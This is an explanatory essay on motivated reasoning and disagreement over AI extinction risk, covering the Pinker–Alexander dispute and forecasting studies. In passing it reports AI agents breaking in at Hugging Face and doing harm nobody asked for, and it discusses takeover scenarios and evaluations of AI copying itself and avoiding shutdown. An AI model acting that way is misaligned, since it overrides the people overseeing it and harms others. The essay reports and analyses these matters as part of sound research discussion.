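Later research found much the same outside universities. When Irene Scopelliti and colleagues surveyed more than 600 American residents in 2015, over 85% thought they were less biased than average, and only one person said they were more biased. Intelligence doesn't seem to help, since Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that students who did better on tests of thinking had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots about their own biases.

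Pronin's explanation is that we judge ourselves and others by different evidence. To find out whether we are biased, we look inward for a biased thought, and we don't find one because motivated reasoning is mostly unconscious. We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge them by what they say and what they stand to gain. A researcher at an AI company may honestly check whether her shares influence her views and find only technical reasons for optimism. A campaigner outside the company may think the shares obviously explain her optimism, yet find only concern for humanity when he examines his own motives. Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) found that people stopped claiming to be less biased than others after reading about how little introspection reveals.

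Suspecting bias also changes how people treat each other. In experiments published in 2008, Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and responded more aggressively when led to see an opponent as biased. People who responded aggressively then looked more biased to others, and less worth cooperating with. Kennedy and Pronin call this a conflict spiral, in which each person can think he is only reacting to the other's prejudice.

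### Pinker and Alexander

A quarrel between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander that began in September 2026 shows how hard it can be even for two men who admire clear thinking to separate arguments from the people who make them. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has been a prominent skeptic of superintelligence risk for years. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that describes in detail how superintelligence might arrive. In one of its endings, superintelligence kills nearly everyone.

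Pinker and Alexander had once been generous about each other. In *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, Pinker (2021) also called such essays wittier than 99% of the opinion pieces in mainstream media. In an older essay, excerpted in the quotation collection *Steven Pinker*, Alexander defended Pinker from people who had lost respect for him over "all that stupid stuff about AI". He thought respect was the wrong thing to ask about. He called Pinker "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments", and said readers could keep the good ones and throw away the rest.

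By September 2026, Alexander had changed his tone. He told Pinker on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. He also accused Pinker of spreading the claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they live unconventional lives. If Pinker did spread these claims, they are good examples of Bulverism.

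In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologized for any unintended offence and said he had never called Alexander names. He stood by his claim that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, including the famous one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses our bodies as raw material, but insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

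That distinction is sound, but Pinker had not always kept to it strictly. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that discussions of the threat are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI, and that they pile one dubious assumption on another. Those are objections to the reasoning, and anyone can test them by examining the assumptions. In the same passage he said that the people concerned share members and a bad habit of thought with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which he said had "jumped the shark". That remark is about who these people associate with, and his objection would be just as strong without it.

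Pinker has also long said that stories of murderous AI project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence. This claim is harder to classify because it combines an argument about AI with an explanation of why people supposedly get AI wrong. The argument is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and wanting to dominate others is one particular goal, so a system could be intelligent without wanting to dominate. People worried about AI risk answer that a system with quite different goals might still seek power as a means to them. A listener who hears the argument and the explanation together may reasonably feel he is being told that he fears AI because he is a man. By Lewis's rule, Pinker can offer the explanation only after the argument has succeeded.

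Most of Pinker's letter seems to have been about the risks rather than people's motives. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. He also found it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race come from the community that had warned about it. That is a fair criticism of their conduct, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings were right.

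Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He praised Pinker's "trademark reasonable and charitable style" and agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, and he wanted to read it back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He promised to answer Pinker's four arguments first and then move on to "directly impugning your honor".

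Pinker first argued that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, whereas any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on a wide range of tests. He also mentioned a 2017 joke paper that "proves" no machine could be bigger than a human because bigness is hard to define, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

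This is a good reply to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing. It helps less with the rest of the dispute, because comparing intelligence to the size of a cruise ship doesn't address what a superintelligence would want. A skeptic like Ana, who is sure that superintelligence is coming but thinks disaster very unlikely, could accept everything Alexander says here.

Alexander also quoted doubts Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how far systems of this kind would improve. In 2022 the language models of the day couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger ones would go on failing in such ways, but they soon stopped. A list of someone's past mistakes is evidence about him as a witness, even though it can feel like an attack on his character. This one gives us reason to trust Pinker's forecasts of AI progress less, as he had partly conceded, but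 it has no bearing on his argument that intelligence and the desire for power are separate things.

Pinker (2026) answered at far greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and headed his first part "Really? Really?" He quoted the scene from *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons in major cities and drones kill the survivors. He observed that Alexander's probability of human extinction by AI is higher than the betting-market odds of Marco Rubio being nominated for president in 2028. He also remarked that 2027, the year the forecast's authors had thought most likely, was about six weeks away. That joke is good but unfair, because the scene he quoted takes place in mid-2030.

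In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) awards the two men points and finds "more evasion than quarrel". By this scoring, they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, and they disagree only about what kind of thing the machine is. This slightly understates their differences, since IT之家 reports that Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, which goes well beyond Pinker's safety engineering. But a reader who saw only the challenge on X would not have guessed how much they agree on.

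The exchange fits Kennedy and Pronin's spiral only in part. Alexander saw prejudice in Pinker and responded with a challenge, as the spiral predicts, but Pinker replied with compliments. The row may have done some good, since both men then wrote out their arguments in detail, but much of the effort went into arguing over who had insulted whom. This is a single exchange with nothing to compare it with, so we can't tell what would have happened if Alexander had sent a polite list of questions.

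### Who bothers to criticize

People who are worried about AI sometimes complain that their critics are rude and haven't read the arguments. This is often true, but the blogger titotal, who is skeptical of AI doom himself, attributes it to who chooses to respond rather than to the strength of the arguments. In *Motivation gaps* (2024), he argues that people who bother to criticize an idea are often those who dislike it or dislike the people who hold it, while others who find it unconvincing don't bother to reply.

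Suppose 1,000 intelligent people read an argument that AI will probably kill everyone, and 900 of them find it weak. Of these, 880 go back to their own work. The other 20 already disliked the movement behind the argument, so they write scornful articles about it. The 100 who were convinced have a strong reason to spend years defending the argument, since they think everyone's life is at stake. A newcomer will find 100 careful defenders and 20 angry critics, and might well decide that the defenders have won, even though 90% of the readers found the argument weak.

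She would see much the same thing if the 900 were wrong, so the quality of the criticism is a poor guide. She would learn more by paying able people who had no opinion to look for mistakes. The gap in motivation has also narrowed. AI companies and their investors now stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on whether governments believe the warnings, and Pinker cared enough to write an essay that takes 52 minutes to read. If well-funded critics with time to spare still can't find a serious flaw, that will begin to count as evidence for the warnings.

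Money can also buy attacks on people. In *AI #189* (October 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, claimed that opponents of AI safety were responding to its growing support mainly by attacking anyone connected with it, above all effective altruists. He thought they wanted to create "negative polarization", in which people reject a view because they dislike those who hold it. If so, the tactic relies on the genetic fallacy, and it might work. But Mowshowitz is himself describing his opponents' motives, and some critics of effective altruism may simply think it has given bad advice.

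### Does talk of doom encourage violence?

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira says the attacker had joined the online chat of Pause AI, a campaign group Shapira belongs to, and had written about 30 messages there. Shapira recalls that the attacker hinted at taking matters into his own hands, and that other members told him clearly that the group doesn't do that. An apparent copycat attack followed. Critics then accused people who warn of extinction, particularly Eliezer Yudkowsky, of calling for violence.

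The main evidence was a 2023 Time article in which Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems, and said that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. Steven Balik, an investor who debated the matter with Shapira, called this "calling for bombing" and called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". Shapira asked whether that label was itself rather incendiary. Balik also said he thought Yudkowsky was "full of hot air more than anything", which is hard to reconcile with calling him a terrorist.

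Yudkowsky was writing about how states should enforce a treaty, not inviting anyone to attack Altman. Someone can accept a government using force against a country that breaks an agreement without accepting a private citizen setting fire to a house, just as most people who support having police don't support vigilantes. A serious objection to his proposal is that it might start a war.

The critics have a better point about effects. A writer who tells millions of people that a few companies are about to kill their children, and that governments are doing nothing, can't control what every reader will do. Coxon's post had 125 million views. If one view in ten million led somebody towards violence, that would be about a dozen people. Because violence can come from such a tiny fraction of an audience, a single attack is weak evidence about everyone else who shares the attacker's beliefs.

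Both sides use frightening language. Marc Andreessen has claimed that slowing AI down is a form of murder, and a disturbed reader could take that as a reason to attack a regulator. Few people would conclude from this that Andreessen must stop saying AI will cure diseases, or that his forecast is false.

Whether a warning is true doesn't depend on whether it is dangerous to publish. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, people need to hear about it, and the risk that one listener in ten million might turn violent would not justify keeping quiet. But the people giving the warning can admit how uncertain they are, avoid calling engineers murderers, and tell frightened readers about something lawful they can do. They also have a selfish reason to condemn attacks like the one on Altman's house, since burning it down would not have stopped OpenAI, let alone its rivals, and would have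 made it much harder to persuade anyone to pass a law.

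## What happened when concerned and skeptical forecasters worked together?

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued in public, with reputations to protect. In the spring of 2023, 22 people who disagreed just as sharply about AI had discussed it in private, with moderators, hourly pay and instructions to find out what would change their minds. After eight weeks they could explain each other's views fairly well but still disagreed almost as much as before.

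### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, set up the project because an earlier one had ended in much the same way. The earlier project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 169 forecasters went through a four-stage process. Some were specialists in AI or in other dangers such as nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

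*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters discussed the risks for four months, but neither group changed the other's views much, although the organizers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth of that. The experts were also more worried about other dangers, but the difference was much larger for AI, even though the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

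Alexander thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant, by contrast, admitted he had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought AI was overhyped, so he wasn't ready to argue with them. If a lack of time or preparation was the main obstacle to agreement, people with more of both should have come closer together.

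### Eight weeks, 22 people

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results, and a version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

The 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom the institute expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety work, suggested the first of them, and the institute then searched more widely.

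Every forecaster estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction, as well as a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled billions of people would not have counted, though many of the concerned forecasters would think it terrible.

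The skeptics read a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarize the other's view. The rest of the discussion happened on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

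| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The concerned forecasters' median estimate of the risk began 250 times as high as the skeptics' and ended about 170 times as high. Even this small narrowing overstates how much the two groups persuaded each other. Six of the concerned forecasters lowered their estimates, but three of them said the reason was how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take the danger seriously. Among the skeptics, about as many lowered their estimates as raised them, which is why their mean fell while their median rose.

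Scholars who take part in such projects don't usually switch sides, but more of them report some change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. At least some of those scholars had run new experiments together, whereas the 22 forecasters could only discuss events that hadn't happened yet.

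The way the institute chose people also made a large shift less likely. The skeptics had already been through one long attempt to persuade them, and anyone it had convinced would have been ineligible for the second. Each side had only 11 people, all picked because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from the figures what AI researchers or forecasters in general think.

Open Philanthropy funded the study and helped choose the concerned group, and its staff spoke at one of the question sessions. If it hoped to see skeptics won over, the result was disappointing, and the institute still published it, which makes bias in the headline finding less likely. The funder's influence on who spoke for the concerned is a more serious problem, because a different 11 people might have made a different case.

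### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which Alexander had suggested, was that people hadn't engaged with each other's arguments or didn't understand them.

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did, saying that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The skeptics were just as good at describing the concerned group's case, which was that AI is progressing fast, nobody knows how to align it, and companies have reasons to be careless. Skeptics also listed an argument for concern that the concerned seldom did: people should be very careful about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely.

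In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation, but in their conclusion they call it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems more accurate. A person can summarize an argument accurately without feeling its force, as Yoshua Bengio says he did when he read Stuart Russell's book. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the skeptics. Still, the participants had heard the arguments, so ignorance of them can't explain a gap this large.

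### Looking for a question that would settle it

The two groups may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon, in which case they should agree once they know what has happened. To test this, the institute asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger issue. Nearly all had to have an answer by 2030. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. It asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and about an hour's work on another four.

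A good crux has to matter, but it also has to be uncertain. Suppose a concerned person starts at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it does, she will drop to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Her numbers are consistent because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If the average came to anything else, she would already have a reason to change her estimate today.

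To measure how much she would learn, the institute used a standard formula for the uncertainty in a probability *p*:

uncertainty = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Uncertainty measured this way is zero for someone who is sure and highest at 50%. At 25% it is 0.562. Her uncertainty would fall to 0.232 if the event happened and rise to 0.608 if it didn't, for a weighted average of 0.533. Resolving the crux would therefore remove about 5% of her uncertainty on average, whereas knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. For half of the concerned, the best question on the list would remove at least that 5%. For half of the skeptics, the best question would remove at least 9.5%, but they had far less uncertainty to begin with.

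The question most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some version of the question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

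The report uses the pair for whom the question had a middling effect as its example, and gives them the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, began at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

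If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will be about 30 points apart, further than when they started. If it doesn't, they will be 19.2 points apart. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR will find them. On the logarithmic scale the study uses to measure disagreement, they can expect to end up 5.35% closer. Applying that percentage to their starting gap of 22.7 points leaves 21.48. (A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives about 21.7.) So one of the best questions that 22 well-informed people could find in two months would be expected to narrow a 23-point gap by about one point.

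Most of that small gain would come from Yael becoming less worried if nothing alarming turned up by 2030. Many skeptics would react more strongly than Blake to a finding of danger. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of having to. That chance is low partly as a matter of logic, because someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%. If she did, the average of the estimates she expects to hold later would already be above 0.1%.

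The forecasters' answers to other questions show how differently the two groups would react to the same news. In this table, "risk" means the median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if the event happens. Before any such news, the medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk |
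|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the concerned accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

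A theoretical solution to alignment would nearly end the concerned forecasters' worry but wouldn't change the median skeptic's view at all. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. This may partly reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw such a change as a sign that important news had come out, since people they trust would not change their minds without good reason. The study can't separate the two explanations, but it suggests why the other camp responds so little when a famous alignment researcher calms down or becomes alarmed.

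Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. For the median person in both groups, it would make no difference if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, if AI became a partisan issue, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. But ten people thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI that made everyone rich must be under control, and others that an AI able to do so would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

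All these results assume that people know how they would react to future events, and there is reason to doubt that. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because politicians were paying attention. When asked for a quick reaction to AI killing people in two incidents, the second worse than the first, the median concerned participant said it would raise the risk to 37%. When the institute asked again and gave them an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their initial estimate. They may have considered how governments would respond, but such a large change is a reason not to rely heavily on these estimates.

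### The next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expect different things in the more distant future. The study found both its closest agreement and one of its largest disagreements on this topic.

Both groups expected that by 2100 there would be powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it never would.

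These skeptics expected AI that could do most intellectual work within the lifetime of today's children, but thought it would be a very long time before AI ran the world. Their view doesn't quite match that of Ben, who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence, or Ana, who is sure it's coming but thinks it will be safe. In follow-up calls and written comments, the skeptics explained the delay by pointing to self-driving cars, which handled most situations years before they could handle the rest. They also thought robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to use the most powerful systems. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% for the median concerned forecaster.

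At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, whether caused by AI itself or by people misusing it.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
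| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

The totals, 40% and 30%, are close, but both the list of outcomes and the period had changed. The totals therefore don't show that the two groups agree about the danger and disagree only about when it will come. The new list includes a miserable but populous world, which doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. The skeptics thought something on this list was about sixty times as likely to happen before 2100 as an existential catastrophe, so they may still think extinction is very unlikely in any century.

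When the danger comes also matters a great deal for what people should do now. Someone who expects it in the 2300s can reasonably leave most of the work to people who will know far more about AI. No one has shown that forecasters can predict such things even thirty years ahead, let alone a thousand. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about politics that were settled within two years.

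### What normally happens

The last explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. It seems to explain the most, but it is the least firmly established of the four because Rosenberg and colleagues support it with what participants wrote and said rather than with a separate test.

The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. People have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, new technologies take decades to spread, and predictions of sudden upheaval have mostly been wrong. The concerned forecasters started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. As humans reached one continent after another, most of the large mammals there died out. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill us all or that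 we will go on living safely beside something smarter than ourselves.

Forecasters who start this far apart can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. Suppose both sides learn something that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. A skeptic at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and a concerned forecaster at 25% should move to about 77%. Both would have updated correctly, but they would be much further apart in percentage points.

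The groups also differed in how much they trusted long arguments. Skeptics said that a long chain of things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and that long chains seldom hold. One of the concerned, whom the report calls Teshi, agreed about chains but said that a long list of things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The choice between listing what must go wrong and listing what must go right also separated Joe Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe from Nate Soares's three conditions for avoiding one. The forecasters were divided over it even after weeks of discussion, when each side could see exactly what the other was doing.

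For example, Blake asked who in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach on Earth, and why an AI would go to that trouble to kill every human. The concerned forecasters answered that an AI could wipe us out without wanting us dead. Teshi compared it to the way humans have reshaped most of the planet's surface with little regard for other mammals. Blake thought this was another plausible story with nothing to test it against. In one call he said that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory". Each side could think the other was refusing to answer, but they disagreed about what kind of answer would be good enough.

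### Motives and temperament

The forecasters' views changed little despite extensive, careful discussion, so the Forecasting Research Institute wondered how much explicit arguments shape beliefs about AI. It suggested that worldviews people find hard to put into words might matter more, or "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences unrelated to evidence. It pointed readers to research on motivated reasoning, including Ziva Kunda's review. But the study did not measure anyone's motives, so it can't show whether they played a part.

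The project didn't measure personality either, though the organizers noticed some differences. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and were quicker to write emails, so they may be more conscientious. But their extra reading and meetings could also explain these differences, as could the diligence anyone needs to become a superforecaster, whatever they think of AI. Some early readers guessed that the concerned are more open to new experiences. Careful people can be wrong, so even a real difference in personality wouldn't show which group was right.

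Andrew Little's result about priors is a reason not to treat the lack of movement as evidence of motivated reasoning on either side. People who start far apart and reason without bias will also remain far apart, and conversation had given these participants little new evidence about AI. Six of the concerned forecasters became less worried during two exciting months for AI and none became more worried, which counts slightly against the idea that they were protecting their careers or their sense of mission.

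### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes will stay open until 2030, but some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can already be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions settled by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, climate change and pandemics. Superforecasters and experts did equally well overall, so the results don't show which group to trust about 2100.

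On at least one question, both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that had reached gold-medal standard. The experts were closer, but the accuracy of one forecast about mathematics is weak evidence of whether AI will want to harm anyone. In the later study, the median participant in either group would hardly have changed their view of the risk if AI had solved new mathematical problems.

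The institute's expert panel doesn't settle the matter either. Its forecast that AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040 is about how important AI will be. Both groups in 2023 already expected powerful AI, but they disagreed about whether people would keep control of it.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears more directly on their dispute. Skeptics had said that demonstrations would change their minds where theory didn't, and here AI agents did serious harm that nobody had asked for. The break-in does not by itself answer the question about METR, which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If an evaluator reaches that conclusion by the end of 2030, the median skeptic of 2023 should, by their own forecast, move to 1%. The concerned would still think that far too low, but one skeptic, called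 Gus in the report, had told them during the project that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

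## Can attention to motives narrow the disagreement?

After eight weeks of discussion in 2023, the 22 forecasters could describe each other's arguments well but had barely changed their estimates. The arguments may not have been the main obstacle to agreement. Seth Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* suggests that people often keep disagreeing because some conclusions are emotionally hard to reach, and that lowering those barriers "may do more than adding more evidence".

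The hopeful claim is that if each side saw its own motives and judged the other's fairly, their estimates of the risk would move closer together. Whether they would depends on how large the biases are. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a skeptic puts it at 0.10%, the median starting estimates in 2023, and that wishes have distorted their odds by the same factor in opposite directions. Removing the bias divides the concerned forecaster's odds by that factor and multiplies the skeptic's by it. The table uses the factors that Herd guessed for different kinds of thinker.

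| If both had the biases of | Concerned, without bias | Skeptic, without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Someone very careful | 19% | 0.14% |
| An average scientist | 13% | 0.23% |
| An average participant in a study | 4.8% | 0.66% |
| Someone motivated, in an echo chamber | 0.74% | 4.3% |

If both had the biases of an average scientist, the concerned forecaster's estimate would still be about 55 times the skeptic's. In the bottom row they swap places, which could happen only if each person's opinion came almost entirely from wishful thinking. The calculations also assume that the biases point in opposite directions. If both people overrate the danger because they like to think their field is important, removing that bias would lower both estimates and leave the ratio about the same.

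Examining their motives could also help people without bringing their estimates of the risk closer together. They might become better calibrated, so that the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. This could widen the disagreement, for instance if a skeptic had raised his estimate only to fit in with worried colleagues and then lowered it again. People might also dislike each other less, or agree on what governments should do while still disagreeing about the odds.

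### Experiments on reducing bias

The best-known remedy is to consider the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested it in *Considering the opposite*, using two experiments with a total of 150 participants. One experiment was about how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the other was about how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made opposite possibilities easier to notice. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

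Someone worried about AI could apply the method to the break-in at Hugging Face by asking what she would have concluded if OpenAI's agents had stayed within their limits. If she would have said that the test was too easy to prove anything, she should not treat the break-in as strong evidence of danger either.

Lord and colleagues changed how people judged evidence by having them consider the opposite, but later results are less impressive. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the method on people whom a high starting figure had made too generous towards a supplier. Considering the opposite lowered some of their ratings slightly and left others unchanged, and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again fell from 74% to 68%. The problem may also be rarer than people think. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that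 people sometimes become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but not often.

According to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, the method may work because people who think of an opposite possibility simply split the difference, or feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle. That improves answers to many questions. But if the forecasters at 25% and 0.10% each moved halfway to 50%, they would end up at 37.5% and about 25%. The gap between them would halve and the skeptic's estimate would rise about 250-fold, though neither would have learned anything about AI.

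Democrats and Republicans became less biased about each other's motives when Adam Waytz and colleagues paid them for accuracy. Herd reads research on accuracy incentives as suggesting that people reason better when they care more about being right than about defending an identity. Some of the improvement may be in what people say rather than in how they reason, since payment gives someone who usually repeats her party's line a reason to give her real opinion.

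Paying people for accuracy about extinction runs into a peculiar difficulty. Suppose a forecaster says that the chance of catastrophe is *p*. A standard scheme would pay her

100 × (1 − *p*²) dollars if there is no catastrophe, and
100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) dollars if there is one.

A forecaster paid for accuracy would normally earn most, on average, by stating the probability she actually believes. But if the catastrophe would kill her, any payment due afterwards is worthless to her, so she does best to say zero whatever she believes. An organizer can avoid this problem by paying for forecasts of nearer events, such as those central to the disagreement that will be settled by 2030, though we may learn little about extinction from the answers.

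Other researchers have tried to correct what people believe about their opponents. The experiments in *Political polarization* were about the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that other people know what we know. Partisans who overestimated what their opponents knew also judged them more harshly, since someone who knows the truth and still opposes it seems malicious. Prompting partisans to think about how differences in knowledge lead to different opinions made these judgments less negative, though it may not have changed anyone's mind about the issues.

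The participants in those studies were political partisans, but people can easily make the same mistake about AI. A safety researcher may assume that a skeptical professor has read the arguments about instrumental convergence and is ignoring them, but most of the experts in Severin Field's survey barely knew the term. The professor may assume that the researcher knows as much as he does about how often AI research has disappointed people. Each would probably think better of the other after learning what the other didn't know. The forecasters of 2023 had already learned what the other side knew, so this remedy could do little more for them.

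A person can also argue the other side's case. Researchers have tested a version of this on people who had believed an invented study. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, 504 of 876 participants moved towards the false claim, and 364 of those 504 still leaned that way after learning that it was false. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes an earlier experiment that compared several remedies. Some participants had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view, some were given three such arguments to think about, and others were trained to be aware of the bias. The researchers report that the ready-made arguments and the training were effective.

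That is encouraging, because it shows that people can correct a belief even after it has taken hold. But the researchers knew which belief was false and could say so, while nobody can tell Nadia, the invented engineer, which of her beliefs about superintelligence to give up.

Arguing a case can also create a bias. In Andrew Little and Salvatore Nunnari's second experiment, people leaned towards whichever side they had to argue. A skeptic who spends a month making the case for danger might become more worried, even if the case is weak. The 2023 forecasters did a milder exercise on AI risk itself when they summarized each other's views, and their estimates hardly moved. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the exercise had any effect.

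### Looking for a double crux

People in the AI debate have their own methods, including one from CFAR, the organization that ran workshops on clear thinking. Duncan Sabien described it in *Double Crux — A Strategy for Mutual Understanding*. Two people who disagree about one statement look for a second that they also disagree about, where either of them would change their mind about the first if they changed their mind about the second. If they find one, they can check it instead of trying to refute each other's conclusions.

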